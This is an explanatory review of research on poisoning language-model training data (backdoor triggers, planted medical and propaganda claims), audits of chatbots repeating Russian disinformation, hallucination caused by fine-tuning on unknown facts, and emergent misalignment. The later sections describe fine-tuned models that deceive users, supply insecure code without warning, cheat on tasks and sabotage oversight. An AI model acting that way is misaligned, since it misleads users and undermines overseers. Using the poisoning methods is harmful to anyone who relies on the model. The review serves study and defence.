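If an attacker can plant only a few hundred pages, those pages make up a smaller share of a larger dataset, so one might expect them to have less effect. Earlier pretraining experiments built in this assumption by giving the attacker a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, that would mean planting 260 million tokens.

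### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the percentage of planted documents hardly matters. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model normally got 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the text and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

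The planted documents were meant to create a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish when a prompt contains a particular phrase, but write normally otherwise. With 250 documents, the phrase raised the perplexity of the output by more than 200 at every model size. A rise of 50 already indicates visibly damaged text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest dataset was

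250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%,

or about one token in 620,000. In the smallest model's usual dataset, the same documents made up 0.0035%. The share fell 22-fold and the backdoor worked about as well.

The 600-million-parameter model needed about the same number of planted documents whether it trained on 6 billion tokens or 24 billion. Adding clean text therefore gave little protection against this backdoor, even when the model stayed the same size. Keeping the size fixed matters because larger models can learn more from each example, which might have made up for the dilution.

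The number of planted examples also mattered most in two other experiments. In one, the researchers resumed pretraining an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made very little difference.

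These results support only limited conclusions. Gibberish after a rare phrase is fairly harmless, and none of the experiments planted a false fact. A 13-billion-parameter model is also small by current standards. Phi-4 was trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens. In a training set that size, 250 such documents would make up 0.000004% of the tokens, and nobody has shown that they would be enough to produce the same effect. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

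Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic points out that developers can inspect the dataset and the finished model after the attacker has chosen what to plant, which gives them another advantage.

### Planted claims that face competition

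The trigger phrase presumably appeared almost nowhere outside the planted documents, so adding more clean text gave the model very few examples of any other response to it. This may be the main reason dilution failed, although Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation.

When a subject is well documented, a larger training set can dilute planted false claims with more accurate text. Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents saying that a certain vaccine causes blindness in a dataset of 12 billion tokens that already has 1,000 accurate documents about the vaccine. The planted documents make up 20% of the documents on the subject. If the dataset grows to 260 billion tokens with the same mix of subjects, it will have about 21,700 accurate documents, and the same 250 planted documents will make up only 1.1%. The larger dataset should be safer, since consistent errors do the most damage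 when they outnumber accurate statements. But if no other document mentions the subject, the planted share is 100% whatever the size of the dataset.

This suggests that a large dataset protects a model only on subjects the dataset covers well. The reasoning is plausible, but testing it properly would require planting the same false claim about common and rare subjects in datasets of several sizes.

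### False medical claims

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and their co-authors (2025) simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular training dataset, by adding medical misinformation that a language model had written. One of their examples is an invented study about the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

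Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data, or one token in 100,000, significantly increased the risk of medically harmful output, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team's leader, Eric Oermann, is a neurosurgeon. That is about six times the share that the 250 documents made up in the backdoor study's largest dataset. Because the researchers aimed the misinformation at particular medical topics, its share of the text on those topics must have been much higher than 0.001%.

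The most popular open medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. A benchmark that covers all of medicine may have only a few questions on the topics an attacker chose, and a model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly but still write something dangerous in a longer answer. Similarly, ordinary quality scores did not detect the poisoned translation models.

The team proposed checking what a model writes against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. The check doesn't depend on how the model works, so a hospital could use it without seeing the model's training data. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content, so about 8% got through. That figure doesn't measure how often the check would flag correct statements by mistake, which could happen when a new treatment is missing from the database.

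A model that repeats one of these claims is repeating a learned falsehood, and any intent to deceive is the attacker's.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to poison chatbots outside a laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. The sites publish no original articles and instead republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, but The Decoder reports that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, so human readers are probably not the main audience. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

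A month later NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, published an audit that tested ten leading chatbots on 15 of the network's false stories. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time. The chatbots identified the story as disinformation in another 48% of answers and gave no clear answer in 18%, according to The Decoder.

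Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed the figure and the explanation. They criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for including in its count some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test in April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and collected 416 answers.

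Only 21 of the answers (5%) supported the disinformation, and two thirds of those came from Gemini. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot, and only four of these used the site to support a false claim. But a third of the other 30 presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives it more credit than it deserves.

All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, such as those about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. None came from the three questions about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for one of these subjects finds and uses mainly unreliable pages.

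The pattern supports this explanation, but the evidence is thinner than the number of answers suggests, because all 416 came from the same 13 questions. The two explanations are also more compatible than the paper's title implies. A network that publishes millions of articles will cover many subjects that nobody else does, and a propagandist can create a data void by inventing an event, since reliable newspapers seldom report that something did not happen. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that data voids can be artificial. Their results are better evidence about where planted claims work than about whether anyone planted them on purpose.

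### Text learned in training and text found by search

Neither audit shows that the Pravda network changed what any model learned. Live search retrieves pages without changing the model's parameters, so a planted page can affect answers within days of going online and stop affecting them once the search program excludes it. A claim learned in pretraining remains in the parameters until the developer trains the model further or replaces it.

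When a chatbot cites a Pravda site, that is evidence that it found the claim through search. To find out whether the model also learned the claim in training, an auditor could ask the same question with search turned off. If the claim first appeared after the model's training data ended, the model must have found it through search. NewsGuard described the Pravda network as infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", but many people took its audit as proof of poisoned training data.

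The network's articles may well have reached training data too. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Wikipedia editors citing Pravda sites as sources. But a text's presence in training data doesn't establish that it changed any answers.

The evidence about Chinese state media is better. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, matched text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. These made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents, but as much as 24% of those mentioning certain political leaders or institutions. The overall percentage therefore greatly understates how much of the text on a sensitive subject comes from one source.

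The researchers then gave Llama-2-13b additional pretraining on such state media documents. After as few as 6,400 of them, its answers to Chinese-language questions about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This is direct evidence that the training changed the model's answers. But the documents came at the end of its training, when there was little other text to offset their effect. Also, a favourable answer is not necessarily false.

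State media can also dominate the web text in a language even when no one is trying to influence AI systems. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured state media's share of the pages in a large collection of web text.

| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those pages from state-controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| English (2025) | 0.19% | 93% |
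| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Maori | 6.8% | 0% |

Publicly funded broadcasters with editorial independence supply the rest. In English, the state-controlled share of these pages was only 39% in 2013. Much of the recent increase came from independent outlets blocking the programs that collect web pages, so a developer who honors those blocks may get a less reliable dataset.

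In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues gave models state media articles to read while they answered questions about territorial disputes. The answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media the model had read. State media can influence a model through training or through search, and the remedies differ. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports filtering Russian-language text on certain subjects out of the training data, because Russian law suppresses opposing views on them. This filtering would not affect pages the model later finds by search.

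### Audits in 2026

Later audits produced very different figures, mostly because their questions were different. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so the chatbots probably relied mainly on search. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

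NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, which earlier audits had not done. The chatbots challenged false stories more often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries above the search results did so less often, though they too debunked the stories most of the time. This comparison is more useful than a failure rate alone to a user deciding where to look something up.

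The research group Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported the claims, 31% used them without naming their source, and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index tested language models on subjects it chose because Kremlin-aligned sites promote them and mainstream outlets ignore them. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of those answers and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers.

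One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral gave a different answer each of the eight times it was asked. Some answers stated the capture as fact, and another said there was no evidence for it. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. That was a good answer given what was online, even though it counts as repeating the claim.

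The largest audit, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), found much lower rates. Its system generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. When the questions were about the propaganda's claims, fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with it, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

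| Audit | Subject of the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Widely debunked and obscure Russian claims | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR | 15 recent false stories from three countries | About 25% failed to debunk it clearly |
| Demos | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | About 17% supported the claim |
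| GDI | Claims without mainstream coverage | 70–71% repeated it, 20–34% as true |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin propaganda and news about Ukraine | Under 10% agreed with the propaganda |

The choice of questions is a better explanation for the higher figures in earlier audits than small sample size, which Greene and Shapiro think is the main reason those audits overstated the problem. A small sample makes a figure less certain, but it doesn't by itself make it too high. Greene and Shapiro's figure is probably the best guide to what people see when they ask about the war in general, while GDI's shows what can happen on the subjects where a chatbot is most vulnerable. The models and scoring rules also differed, so the table cannot show whether chatbots improved between 2025 and 2026.

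The wording of a question also matters. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. According to The Insider, chatbots in the audit cited Russian state-linked sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to manipulative ones.

Blocking known propaganda sites may help less than expected. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches, and it then retrieved listed sites for only 1 of 34 answers, down from 30 of 34. The number of answers that agreed with the claim did not clearly change (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), though the test was too small to rule out a real difference. Other sites may have carried the same claims, and blocking a site does not ensure that Claude finds an accurate one instead.

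Adding accurate text looks more promising. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that chatbots make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and other researchers have found that once fact-checking articles enter a model's training data, they can greatly improve its answers about false stories.

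## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Fine-tuning a model on accurate text can also make it less reliable. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer questions about its staff, wards and procedures, so it writes a few thousand questions with correct answers and fine-tunes a general model on them. Afterwards, the model may get other questions wrong that it used to get right.

The hospital could let the model look things up instead. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) note in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* that this requires a suitable collection of documents and that searching it slows down the answers. Methods such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones, have also made fine-tuning inexpensive.

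### Sorting facts into known and unknown

Researchers studying this problem must first find out which facts are new to the model. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did this for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had been pretrained but not fine-tuned. They asked the model each question ten times, each time after a different set of four sample questions with answers. Each time, they recorded the model's most probable answer and randomly sampled 16 more according to its probabilities. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the questions into four categories.

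| Category | Most probable answers | Random draws | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

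About a third of the questions were labeled unknown. The label seems reliable, since no fine-tuned model got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

Gekhman and colleagues then built fine-tuning sets of equal size and varied the share of unknown examples from 0% to 100%. In the experiments that compared single categories, each set had 6,142 examples. The test questions were about other people and places, so a model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining. They trained the model for 50 epochs, or passes through the set, by which time it reproduced every training answer.

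### Slow learning, then a loss of old answers

The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. As it learned the rest, accuracy fell. The table compares peak accuracy with accuracy at the end of training.

| Fine-tuning examples | All test questions | Highly known test questions |
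|---|---|---|
| All highly known | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| All maybe known | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| All weakly known | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% |
| All unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% → 41.8% | 98.0% → 95.5% |

After fine-tuning only on facts it did not know, PaLM 2-S wrongly answered 44% of the questions it had reliably answered before. The training set was entirely true, so these errors are hallucinations about facts the model already knew, rather than falsehoods it learned in fine-tuning.

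A set with no known examples is an extreme case. For mixed sets, a simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole set. Take a set that is half known and half unknown. A model that has learned only the known half should score 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%. Once it has learned the other half too, the formula gives 36.4%, a loss of about 4 points. The measured loss was also about 4 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

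The damage spread to types of questions that weren't in the training set. For instance, training on where places are located could lead to errors about who founded a company. But accuracy on such questions fell by at most 6 points, compared with 14 on the types that were in the set.

Stopping training at the peak made the unknown examples almost harmless. Removing those examples also worked, and the model then lost little accuracy even if training continued. Neither remedy helps the hospital much, because the model will not learn the new facts if training stops early or leaves them out. Stopping early is also harder when a developer trains a model on many tasks at once, since accuracy on each task may peak at a different time.

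Fine-tuning only on the best-known facts would also be a mistake. The "maybe known" examples gave the best overall accuracy, mainly by improving the model's answers to other questions that it had answered inconsistently.

### Ten training questions

Gekhman and colleagues measured how fine-tuning on new facts affects what a model already knows. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed that when a model can't answer a question, it imitates the answers given to the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning set.

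Suppose a firm has ten training questions about where companies were founded. It asks the model each question 12 times and, as Kang and colleagues did, calls a question unfamiliar if more than six of the answers are wrong. Four of the ten questions turn out to be unfamiliar, and their correct answers are Leeds, Leeds, Oslo and Lima.

Fine-tuning uses the same penalty as pretraining, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. For the four unfamiliar companies, nothing the model has learned connects the name to a city. It can reduce the penalty by making the same guess for all four, and the best guess is 50% Leeds, 25% Oslo and 25% Lima. The average penalty is then about 1.0, compared with 4.6 for a model that spreads its probability evenly over a hundred cities. Memorising all four answers would bring the penalty to zero, but that takes longer.

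The firm then asks about an eleventh company. If the theory is right, the response depends on how the firm labelled the unfamiliar examples.

| Labels in the training set | If the new company is unfamiliar | If the new company is familiar |
|---|---|---|
| The true city for all ten | Leeds half the time, otherwise Oslo or Lima | The right city |
| "I don't know" for the four unfamiliar ones | "I don't know" | The right city |
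| "I don't know" for four chosen at random | "I don't know" about 40% of the time, otherwise a guess | "I don't know" about 40% of the time, otherwise the right city |

No real model would learn such neat rules from ten examples, but Kang and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on trivia questions with these three kinds of label. The model trained with "I don't know" labels on the unfamiliar examples abstained more often as the test questions became less familiar. The model trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels assigned at random abstained equally often on easy and hard questions. In a multiple-choice experiment, the researchers made B or C the correct answer to every unfamiliar training question. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's probabilities moved towards half B and half C.

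Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but increasingly abstained when doing so scored 0. When abstaining scores 0, answering has a higher expected score only if the model is more than 60% likely to be right.

### How well "I don't know" labels work

Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabelling on the set in which half the facts were unknown to the model. The table gives their results as answers per 100 test questions.

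| Labels on unknown examples | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers, at the peak | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| True answers, after 50 epochs | 39 | 61 | 0 |
| "I don't know", at the peak | 36 | 22 | 41 |
| "I don't know", after 50 epochs | 34 | 21 | 44 |

Relabelling gave users 7 fewer right answers and 35 fewer wrong ones at the peak. It also prevented most of the later decline. Phi-4's developers used a similar method, which again requires the hospital to give up on teaching the model the new facts.

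The remedy works less well when a false association causes the error. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that names Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two often appear together. They trained models to refuse questions the models had got wrong. The refusal rate reached 82% where the model had no strong association with the subject, but only 33% where it had a misleading one. Inside the model, recalling a misleading association looks much like recalling a fact, so the training has little basis for telling them apart. These errors were more common for well-known subjects, which users probably ask about most.

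Whether a model abstains can also depend on the prompt. In an experiment in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model no longer abstained on any unanswerable question.

### Results on newer models

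Gekhman and colleagues tested only PaLM 2-S, but later work has found the same effect in other models. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points. When the unknown facts were left out of the training data, accuracy stayed around 96%.

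LoRA doesn't prevent the problem. Pletenev and colleagues used it to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 1 and 3,000 unknown facts, then tested the model on about 21,000 questions. After training on just ten new facts, the model became less reliable on 24.5% of the questions and more reliable on 2.1%. Adding ten well-known facts for each new one changed these figures to 15.8% and 6.8%, but it also slowed learning. In the same number of epochs, the model learned 98% of 3,000 new facts without the well-known facts and 48% with them. Fine-tuned models were also less likely to decline to answer.

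In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that the overall share of unknown facts can be misleading. They invented people with a birth year, death year, university and major, and taught a model about some of them before fine-tuning. Even a small number of unknown examples about one attribute, such as university, did serious damage if all the examples about that attribute were unknown. The same number did much less harm when mixed with known examples about that attribute. So if a hospital fine-tunes a model on mostly familiar questions about opening hours but entirely new questions about staff, the overall share could hide a problem.

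The order of the training examples matters too. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts first and known ones last. When the known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples in at random worked less well.

### A habit of answering, or damaged memories?

The original explanation was that a model fine-tuned on answers it has no basis for learns to answer whether or not it knows. Kang and colleagues' experiments support this for unfamiliar questions, because changing only the labels changed the responses. But a habit of guessing does not easily explain why a model would forget the location of a city it always located correctly before.

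Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found direct evidence of forgetting in a small model trained on invented biographies. When they fine-tuned it on new people, its accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Continuing to train on some of the old biographies only partly prevented this.

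Kaplan and colleagues tested whether learning new facts makes a model worse at recalling similar facts it already knew. They taught a model the countries of invented places. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the new places had city-like names and by no more than 4 when they had codes. With 10,000 facts, the drop grew steadily as the names became more city-like, from 2.1 points for pure codes to 10.3 for the city-like names.

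This is strong evidence against the idea that the model simply runs out of room, since a million codes would fill it too. It is weaker evidence against a learned habit, because the model could learn to guess only about places with ordinary-looking names. Still, interference explains the steady increase better. In Kaplan and colleagues' mathematical account, the disturbance to an old fact grows with

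√(number of new facts × average squared similarity to the old one).

They use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting. That caution is justified because, with the similarities they measured, the formula predicts that a million codes would be more harmful than 10,000 city-like names, which is the opposite of what happened in the experiment.

Researchers also disagree about where in the model the damage occurs. Dang and colleagues found that models trained on unknown facts give less weight to the name in a question, and that restricting changes to the attention layers, which control this weighting, reduced the errors. Zucchet and colleagues found the weighting stable and blame the feed-forward layers, which store many of the facts. Kaplan and colleagues' results fit the second view better. Training only the feed-forward layers caused almost the full loss, whereas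 training only the attention layers caused little loss and taught the model almost none of the new facts. These results don't settle the dispute, because changes in one kind of layer can alter what the other does.

Interference and habit probably both play a part, interference by damaging answers the model used to have and habit by leading it to imitate its training examples when it never had an answer. An organisation that needs the new facts can reduce the interference. Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from the probabilities of an earlier copy of itself, which cut the loss of existing knowledge from 15 points to about 2 while the model learned nearly as many new facts.

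### A small matched set against a large one

These experiments mostly used short questions with one-word answers. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) instead used ordinary chatbot training data, 3,468 prompts with answers written by volunteers. They split each answer into separate claims and tested whether the base model, Qwen 3 4B, could recall each claim in response to several questions. About 79% of the factual claims passed. A stronger model then rewrote the answers to remove the claims that failed, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little of it remained.

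The table shows what happened when the fine-tuned models wrote biographies of 500 people. The counts of unsupported claims follow from the other figures.

| Fine-tuning data | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small set, original answers | 4 | 5,061 | About 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Tülu 3, a much larger set | 1 | 2,689 | About 5,100 | 34.4% |
| Small set, unknown claims removed | 252 | 2,561 | About 2,000 | 56.2% |

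The model trained on the small matched set made almost as many supported claims as the one trained on Tülu 3, and about 60% fewer unsupported ones. It avoided unsupported claims largely by refusing to write half of the biographies, mostly those of people about whom the ordinary model hallucinated. It also refused some questions it could have answered and some requests for creative writing. The model trained on Tülu 3 did better on tests of coding and following instructions, and the two scored about the same on mathematics.

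The two sets differ in more than their match with the model, so Becker and colleagues also ran a test that varied only the share of known claims in the small set. With 100%, 50% and 0% known claims, the share of supported claims in biographies was 51.8%, 39.5% and 39.1%. The model's refusals fell from 214 to 13 to 4, although all three training sets contained the same 302 refusals. The answers in the fully known set contained somewhat more claims, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. It looks as though unknown claims in the other answers cancelled out the effect of the refusals in training.

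Training a model on its own answers does not reliably prevent hallucination. Becker and colleagues also tried this, and only 34.0% of the claims in the biographies had support, slightly fewer than with the volunteers' answers. The model's own answers contain hallucinations, which the training then reinforces.

The results of all these experiments depend on whether the examples match what a particular model has already learned. The number of examples is a poor guide to that match, and examining the dataset alone can't establish it either, because a larger model may already have learned a fact that is new to a model with 4 billion parameters. An organisation that switches models would therefore have to test its examples again.

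## Narrow fine-tuning that produced deceptive answers

Fine-tuning can also change how a model treats its users, even on subjects that the training examples never mention. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025, and in *Nature* in 2026, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The requests were ordinary, such as asking for a function that copies a file. The dataset did not explicitly label the code as insecure, according to Quanta Magazine (2025).

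Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recall in *Conditional misalignment* that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in general.

The rate of harmful answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rates from Betley and colleagues' original study as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% is the better guide, because Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour.

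Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment, so neither the number of examples nor the insecure code alone can explain the harmful answers. In the original examples, unlike in the controls, the assistant gave people insecure code without telling them.

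Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). The model gave harmful answers to the eight questions 7.5% of the time after training on insecure code and 0.2% of the time after training on secure code.

| Test | GPT-4o before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a deception test | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
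| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

Deception showed the largest change. Training on secure code raised the TruthfulQA score, which explains part of the gap between the two fine-tuned models, but training on insecure code still lowered it by 12 points from GPT-4o's original score. Betley and colleagues had found an even lower score, 47.4%. The model trained on insecure code refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate as before, so the training had not simply weakened its safeguards, but it sometimes gave harmful answers to harmless requests.

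### Why this is not hallucination

Fine-tuning a model on facts it hasn't already learned can make it hallucinate, but the insecure-code examples contained no facts about health or history. When GPT-4o was fine-tuned on secure code for the same requests, it answered 83% of TruthfulQA correctly, so it had evidently learned most of the answers. The model trained on insecure code misleads because of the conduct shown in its training examples, not because it lacks facts.

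The most direct evidence of deception concerns the model's code. Quanta Magazine reports that when researchers asked the fine-tuned model to rate the security of its own code from 1 to 100, it rated it 15. The model could assess the code correctly when asked, yet it gave the code to users without a warning. That is deception, but it doesn't prove that the model meant harm, since a model could learn to write flawed code and to describe it accurately without connecting the two.

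This case comes close to fraud, but fraud also requires some gain, and the model had nothing to gain from insecure code. A related experiment comes closer because the model was rewarded for cheating. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to cheat on real programming tasks. It did not become broadly misaligned, but it deceived more, hallucinated more and more often sabotaged attempts to oversee it.

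### How many bad examples it takes

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, varied the number of training examples, using bad career advice instead of code. After one pass through 5,900 examples, the open model OLMo 3 7B gave harmful answers about 45% of the time. Training on a random 5% of the examples (295) led to harmful answers slightly more often than training on the full set, while training on 1% (59) had little effect.

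The failure with 59 examples was partly due to short training. The researchers updated the model after every 16 examples, so one pass through 59 gave it only four updates. When they repeated the 59 most influential examples until the model had received as many updates as it did from the full set, most of the effect returned. Repeating the 59 least influential examples barely raised the rate.

Paulo and colleagues found the influential examples by calculating how training on each one would change the model's parameters and comparing that with the change that would make harmful answers more likely. Removing the most influential fifth of the career advice lowered the rate of harmful answers from 45% to 40%. Removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, while removing a random fifth barely changed it. The ranking worked best for the model used to compute it, so a developer can't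 assume that a dataset cleaned for one model will be equally safe for another.

The share of bad examples matters too. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied how many were bad. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but insecure code had this effect only when it made up 75% of the code examples. Bad advice in every subject they tried caused more misalignment than insecure code did.

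These results give little support to the idea that small datasets cause deception. A few hundred bad examples can be enough to cause it, but 6,000 examples of secure code did no such harm, and adding thousands more examples of bad advice did not reduce the harm much. A small fine-tuning set is risky mainly because a few hundred similar examples can make up all of it.

Small models were not especially prone to the problem either. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. Across 13 models including GPT-4o, larger models tended to show more misalignment (r = 0.67), though a few very large models may account for this. Smaller models can also become misaligned, as the results with career advice show, but insecure code affects them only weakly and the controls may not work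 as expected. When Nadaf fine-tuned a model with 14 billion parameters, 1.8–5.2% of its answers were harmful after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5–8.0% after training on the control, in which the same code was requested for teaching.

### A character that fits the examples

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning shifts the model towards a different character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. A helpful assistant would seldom give somebody dangerous code without a warning. Fine-tuning on examples of this has to make them more probable, and one way is to give more weight to a character who would write them.

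A simplified calculation shows why the teaching control could work. Suppose a model initially treats the odds that the assistant is malicious as 1 to 999, and a malicious assistant is 20 times as likely as a helpful one to supply flawed code without a warning. If the examples are independent, then

odds after n examples = (1/999) × 20ⁿ.

Each example multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 20, so the probability rises to 29% after two examples and 89% after three. If a teacher asks for the flawed code, a helpful assistant would supply it too, so the factor falls to about 1 and the odds barely change. Real fine-tuning works much more gradually and takes far more examples.

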